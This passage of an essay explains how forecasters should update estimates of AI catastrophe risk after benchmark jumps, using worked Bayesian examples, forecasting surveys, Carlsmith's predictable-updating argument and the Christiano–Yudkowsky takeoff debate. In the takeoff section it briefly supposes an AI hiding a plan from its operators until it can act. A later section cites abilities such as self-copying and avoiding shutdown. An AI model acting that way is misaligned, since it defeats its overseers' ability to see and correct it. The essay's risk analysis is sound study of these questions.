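| Risk of catastrophe in that case | 5% | 6% | 12% |
| Chance of a large jump on the benchmark | 5% | 60% | 50% |
| Probability after a large jump | 26% | 47% | 26% |
| Probability after no jump | 90% | 6% | 5% |

Before the release, the overall risk is 0.80 × 5% + 0.12 × 6% + 0.08 × 12%, or 5.7%. A jump is possible under the old trend because measurement error or a lucky match between model and test can produce one. The chance of a jump is only 50% under a faster pace, because a speedup can begin without a visible jump.

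Then the model comes out and the benchmark jumps. The three products are 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040, 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072 and 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.040, which total 0.152. Dividing each by the total gives 26%, 47% and 26%, which raises the overall risk to 7.3%. Without a jump, it would have fallen to 5.4%.

The forecaster has almost abandoned the old trend, but the estimated risk has risen by less than a third. This is because most of the probability that left the old trend went to a one-off shift, which is only slightly more dangerous than the old trend. The jump is strong evidence against the old trend, but it hardly distinguishes a one-off shift from a faster pace, because it had a 60% chance of occurring under a one-off shift and a 50% chance under a faster pace.

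The next release distinguishes much better between the old trend, a one-off shift and a faster pace. Suppose the chance of it scoring at the level expected from a faster pace was 10% under the old trend, 20% after a one-off shift and 70% under a faster pace. If it scores at that level, the probabilities of the three explanations become 9%, 31% and 60%, and the risk estimate rises to 9.5%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls back to 6.3%.

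No benchmark result can raise this forecaster's estimate above 12%, because that is the risk in the worst of the three cases. Someone who starts with these numbers and estimates 30% after a release must have changed their mind about how dangerous fast progress is, and a benchmark score doesn't measure that danger.

### Which inputs matter

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk before the release | Risk after a large jump |
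|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| A jump has a 20% chance under the old trend, not 5% | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| A jump has a 90% chance under a one-off shift, not 60% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Faster pace starts at 4%, and the old trend at 84% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Faster pace starts at 16%, and the old trend at 72% | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| Faster pace carries a 25% risk, not 12% | 6.7% | 10.7% |

The result depends most on how dangerous a faster pace would be, which is also the hardest input to estimate. The best available figures are expert opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The survey asked about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up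 to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

If the example used risks of 2%, 2.4% and 10%, a jump would raise the estimate from 2.7% to 4.3%. That is a much larger proportional rise, but the survey's scenarios differ from each other more than a doubled trend differs from the old one. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

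The effect of pace also depends on the type of harm. The same experts expect the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of five. A forecaster should therefore update estimates of fraud and mass death by different amounts after the same jump.

People often badly misjudge the chance of a jump under the old trend. The base rate of discontinuities in other technologies is of little help with jumps equal to a few months of progress. Selection is a bigger problem. Suppose a company tests its model on 30 benchmarks and publicises the one with the most striking gain. If each benchmark has an independent 5% chance of a fluke, the chance of at least one fluke is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If at least one jump is practically certain in the other two cases, the news that some benchmark jumped should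 raise the risk estimate only from 5.7% to 5.8%. The full 7.3% applies when the forecaster chose the benchmark beforehand.

### Several benchmarks with one cause

Reports of a new model usually mention several jumps. Applying Bayes' rule once for each jump is correct only if the results are independent of each other once the explanation is fixed. Scores on three programming benchmarks may all rise because the developer trained the model on one new collection of code, in which case they provide little more evidence than one benchmark would.

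In the example, counting the first jump three times has little effect on the estimated risk, which is 7.7% instead of 7.3%. The forecaster becomes almost certain that the old trend is over, but most of the probability goes to a one-off shift. Counting the next release three times causes a larger error. The probability of a faster pace rises to 96% instead of 60%, and the risk to 11.7% instead of 9.5%, although the forecaster has no additional information.

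To avoid this, the forecaster can ask how likely each further benchmark was to jump given that the others had. For example, if one programming test jumped, a second might also jump 60% of the time under the old trend and 80% under a faster pace. The likelihood ratio for the second jump would then be about 1.3, compared with ten for the first.

Combining the benchmarks into one index does not remove the problem. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method, even though this would add no new data. The forecasters who moved their dates earlier in November 2026 had a related problem because most of their methods used data from the same company.

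### What a jump does to dates

A one-off shift and a faster pace also leave different amounts of time before a dangerous ability arrives. If the ability is T months away at the old pace, a one-off shift of s months leaves T − s months, and a pace r times as fast leaves T ÷ r months. The table uses a shift of seven months, Mythos Preview's estimated lead in cybersecurity.

| Time left at the old pace | After a seven-month shift | At twice the pace |
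|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.4 years | 5 years |
| 4 years | 3.4 years | 2 years |
| 14 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 1 month | 4 months |

The pace matters far more than the shift for an ability that is years away, but the shift matters more for one less than 14 months away, because a faster pace has too little time to add up. So a forecaster worried about an ability that models almost have should take even a one-off jump seriously.

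The pace also has to last. If it doubles for one year and then returns to normal, that year delivers two years of progress, and an ability that was four years away arrives after three.

If a dangerous ability is expected sooner, the estimated risk over any fixed period that includes its arrival goes up. Suppose the ability is four years away, the harm has a 2% chance of happening in each year after that, and the estimate covers the next six years. At the old pace, the estimate includes two years of danger, and the risk is 4.0%. If the ability arrives seven months earlier, the risk rises to 5.1%. If the pace doubles, it rises to 7.8%. These figures assume that the yearly chance of harm is 2% whenever the ability arrives. If an earlier arrival also gives people less time to build defences, the increase is larger.

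### How soon a doubled pace is detectable

A forecaster who can't tell a shift from a speedup can wait for more data. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, detecting a doubled pace took two to three months. Their method flagged a speedup if the leading models' pace after some date was at least a chosen multiple of the earlier pace.

Noise in the scores affected detection delay more than any other factor. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did, which matters if one company accelerates before its rivals. A fourfold or eightfold speedup was not much easier to detect than a doubling.

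The false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The method could also miss real changes. On actual scores, it showed a 1.95-fold speedup in progress in 2024, just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set.

Suppose the method catches 90% of real doublings, and a forecaster initially puts the chance that the pace has doubled at 8%. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises that to 17% at the average false-alarm rate, 36% at the lowest and 13% at the highest. A single alarm therefore justifies a closer look, but not the conclusion that the pace has doubled.

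Epoch AI adds that the simulations have one sharp break, whereas a real acceleration may be gradual and need other methods. Waiting also has a drawback, because if progress is twice as fast as before, AI advances as much in three months as the forecaster had expected in six.

### From a score to a harm

So far the example has given each case a risk without explaining where it comes from. A higher score leads to harm only through several further steps:

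1. **Carry-over:** the ability works outside the test, on the task that causes the harm.
2. **Access:** someone dangerous can use the model or, if the danger is the model itself, it has the permissions and tools it needs.
3. **Intent or misalignment:** a person wants to cause harm, or the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.
4. **Defences:** safeguards, police, software repairs or vaccines fail to stop it.

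If each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of harm. With illustrative values of 70%, 50%, 10% and 20%, the chance is 0.7%. A benchmark jump mainly affects the first probability, carry-over. Raising it from 35% to 70% would double the risk from 0.35% to 0.7%, and halving the probability of access would cancel that increase.

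The number of people who can use a model can change abruptly without any change in its benchmark scores. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that claims about AI and biological weapons need a sound account of how AI could raise the risk and a robust way to test that account. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute show why a benchmark alone is not enough.

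The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect that result until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already achieved it by April 2025.

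The experts also considered a case in which AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. That raised their median estimate to 1.25%. The estimate fell back to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

By the experts' own figures, o3's result should have raised the estimate fivefold. But when the institute asked a different group of 77 forecasters later in 2025, their median for a slightly broader event was again 0.3%. Comparing different groups gives only weak evidence of how individuals changed their minds, but it suggests that people may announce a large update in advance and then not make it when the result arrives.

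That later survey accompanied an experiment on carry-over, described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. It counted how many completed three basic molecular biology tasks. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

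Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk under possible results of a future experiment. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group did. In their view, even a tenfold gain in laboratory success would raise the risk only about fourfold, because the later steps remain.

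The experiment is a better guide to harm than a written test. It shows that excellent answers did not help novices much in 2025, but the models it used are now more than a year old, so this may no longer be true.

### Predictable updates

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) criticises people who become much more worried each time an impressive model appears. He argues that if they expected such models, they should have been worried already.

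Under Bayes' rule, the present estimate must equal the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example above, a 15% chance of moving to 7.3% and an 85% chance of moving to 5.4% average to the present 5.7%. A forecaster who raises the estimate after every jump but forgets to lower it by 0.3 points after every ordinary release will become steadily more worried without good reason.

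Someone can still predict the likely direction of an update. Carlsmith imagines a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly intelligent. They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate now should be 42%. They will probably raise it to 50%, but the smaller chance of a much larger drop, to 10%, balances this.

The mistake comes from failing to imagine the future case vividly. Before GPT-6 is released, the same person might guess that a frighteningly intelligent version would put the risk at only 20%, and so estimate 18% overall. Then the model comes out and they jump to 50%. Someone could exploit this inconsistency. Before the release, the person would have agreed to accept $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because they expected it to be worth $20. After the release, they would value it at $50.

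The rule also means that the chance of an estimate ever growing by a factor of x is at most 1 in x. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of their estimate ever reaching 10%. The limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%.

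Carlsmith found that his own estimates didn't match how he expected to react to advanced AI. In 2021 he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These imply a risk of about 8% if such AI arrives, but he realised that when facing it he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

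Some people can reasonably expect to become slightly more worried. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should become a little more worried as it approaches, but a rise to 50% would need some other explanation.

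One reader of the essay applied the same reasoning to estimates that swing back and forth. A move from 20% to 30% has at most a two-thirds chance of happening, and a move back to 20% has at most a seven-eighths chance, so the chance of ten such round trips is below half a percent. A forecaster whose estimate rises with each launch and falls again a few weeks later is probably responding to the publicity.

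Carlsmith warns against applying the rule too strictly. People don't have probabilities for every future observation, and an old estimate may have been wrong. In that case, he thinks it is better to admit the mistake than to change the estimate slowly for the sake of consistency. The rule is most useful before a release, to check whether an estimate already includes the progress the forecaster expects.

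### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

The largest disagreement about jumps concerns takeoff, the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. Paul Christiano expects a fairly gradual takeoff, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden one. Yudkowsky argued a similar case against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

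Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a testable form of his position that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss. He reasons that a slightly worse AI will precede an incredibly intelligent one and will already have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky expects growth to remain ordinary until an AI suddenly becomes able to kill everyone.

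Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse AI but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. Small gains can also cross important thresholds. An AI that could hide 95% of a plan from its operators would have reason to wait, but it might act once it could hide the whole plan.

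Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. When people deliberately improve something, they usually find the easy gains early, which leaves less room for a sudden leap.

The two also disagreed about the size of AlphaGo's jump, but even a ten-year lead would not settle the argument. Gradualists can explain a large jump in a field that had few researchers and little money, and believers in sudden takeoff expect such jumps anyway. The likelihood ratio in favor of sudden takeoff is therefore probably only slightly above one. AI Impacts takes a similar view of AlphaZero. It would expect more jumps in AI after a substantial jump on a measure people had already been working to improve, but it could not tell from one case where the next would occur.

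*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* offers another way to frame the disagreement. Most of the improvement may come from existing systems moving along their current curves, or from new systems arriving on much steeper ones. Grace replied that either matters only if one system turns out much better than the last. A benchmark record measures that difference, but it can't show whether a new kind of system is about to arrive.

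Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed about that would be resolved soon. They eventually chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022) reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would be able to solve the hardest problem.

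In July 2025, AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally could give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. Christiano had given a 92% chance that no model would win gold, and Yudkowsky 84%, so that outcome would have raised Christiano's share only from 50% to 52%. An observer should therefore shift much more weight between forecasters when an unlikely event happens than when it doesn't.

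There are good reasons to update by less than that. Christiano wrote that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change little. He had also said beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would mean a smaller update, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that every model failed that problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that models were already performing at about this level before the contest. The result counted against a 2022 forecast but would hardly have surprised someone who had followed the models that spring.

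A gold medal is also compatible with both gradual and sudden takeoff, so the bet is better evidence about who predicts AI mathematics well than about what will happen around the time AI reaches human level.

The disagreement affects how each side should respond to a benchmark jump. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view thinks AI may be very dangerous even if every chart stays smooth. If they put the risk at 40% in all three cases of the worked example, no jump will change their estimate. Someone closer to Christiano's view should treat a change of pace as an important warning and a long period without one as mildly reassuring.

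### What moves sceptical and worried forecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks in 2023 working through their differences by reading, debating and making forecasts together. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

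The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. Even this answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

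Sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies and to demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The worried group cared more about whether research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) was succeeding. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, which dominate public discussion, would do little to change either group's mind.

This is less surprising given what the two groups already agreed on. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. A higher benchmark score mostly confirms what both sides expected. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median sceptic expected that in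 2450 AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

The study was small, and nobody knows how its participants would respond to several cruxes at once. The institute points out that the answers are probably related, which again raises the problem of double counting. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Responding to peers may be sensible, since they may have noticed something important, but if everyone does it, one person's reaction to a benchmark can look like many independent ones.

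Larger surveys also show modest changes in forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's expected importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level eight and agriculture at nine. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

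Experts in the same survey predicted what time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026, at 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Most of the progress expected by December had arrived by early May, so either the panel had underestimated the pace or a one-off shift had come early.

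### Why precautions can change more than the probability

In the worked example, a jump raised the estimate of overall risk from 5.7% to 7.3%. This does not imply that precautions should also increase by about a quarter.

Many precautions are all-or-nothing. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 6%. At 5.7%, it would save $28.5 million on average, less than it costs, and at 7.3% it would save $36.5 million. A small change in the estimate can therefore reverse the decision if it crosses 6%, while a larger change that doesn't cross 6% would not affect it.

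The probability of a faster pace more than tripled, from 8% to 26%, which is a bigger change than the one in overall risk. That figure is relevant to anyone preparing specifically for fast progress, for example by training staff to respond to an emergency.

The time needed to build safeguards strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is certain, because waiting does little harm if progress is slow but may be disastrous if it is fast. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the ability it guards against is four years away at the old pace, a government could wait two and a half years before starting. If the pace has doubled, the government has only six months, and it may need half of that to detect the doubling.

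Successful precautions can also keep the probability from rising. The biosecurity experts' estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25% with a dangerous new ability, then fell to 0.4% with safeguards. Someone who saw only the first and last estimates would miss both changes.

Companies and governments can prepare for a jump by deciding beforehand how they will respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends triggers based on observable events, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. It also recommends conditional forecasts of how the outlook would change under different decisions. Those who choose their triggers in advance are less likely to explain away an awkward result or overreact to an unfamiliar benchmark.

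Some precautions may have been justified before any jump. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The study points out that a 10% chance would be unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. These estimates are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's, partly because the institute only counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least a tenth of humanity. But for anyone who accepts the survey's estimates, a jump is mainly a reminder to take precautions that were already worthwhile.

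Precautions have drawbacks, and many alarms will be false. This favours measures that are easy to reverse, such as extra testing or a few months of restricted access, over permanent ones. In the example, the next release will move the estimated risk to either 9.5% or 6.3%. The $30 million safeguard is clearly worth buying at 9.5% but barely pays for itself at 6.3%. If the estimate falls to 6.3%, a forecaster who had only delayed a release could let it go ahead.
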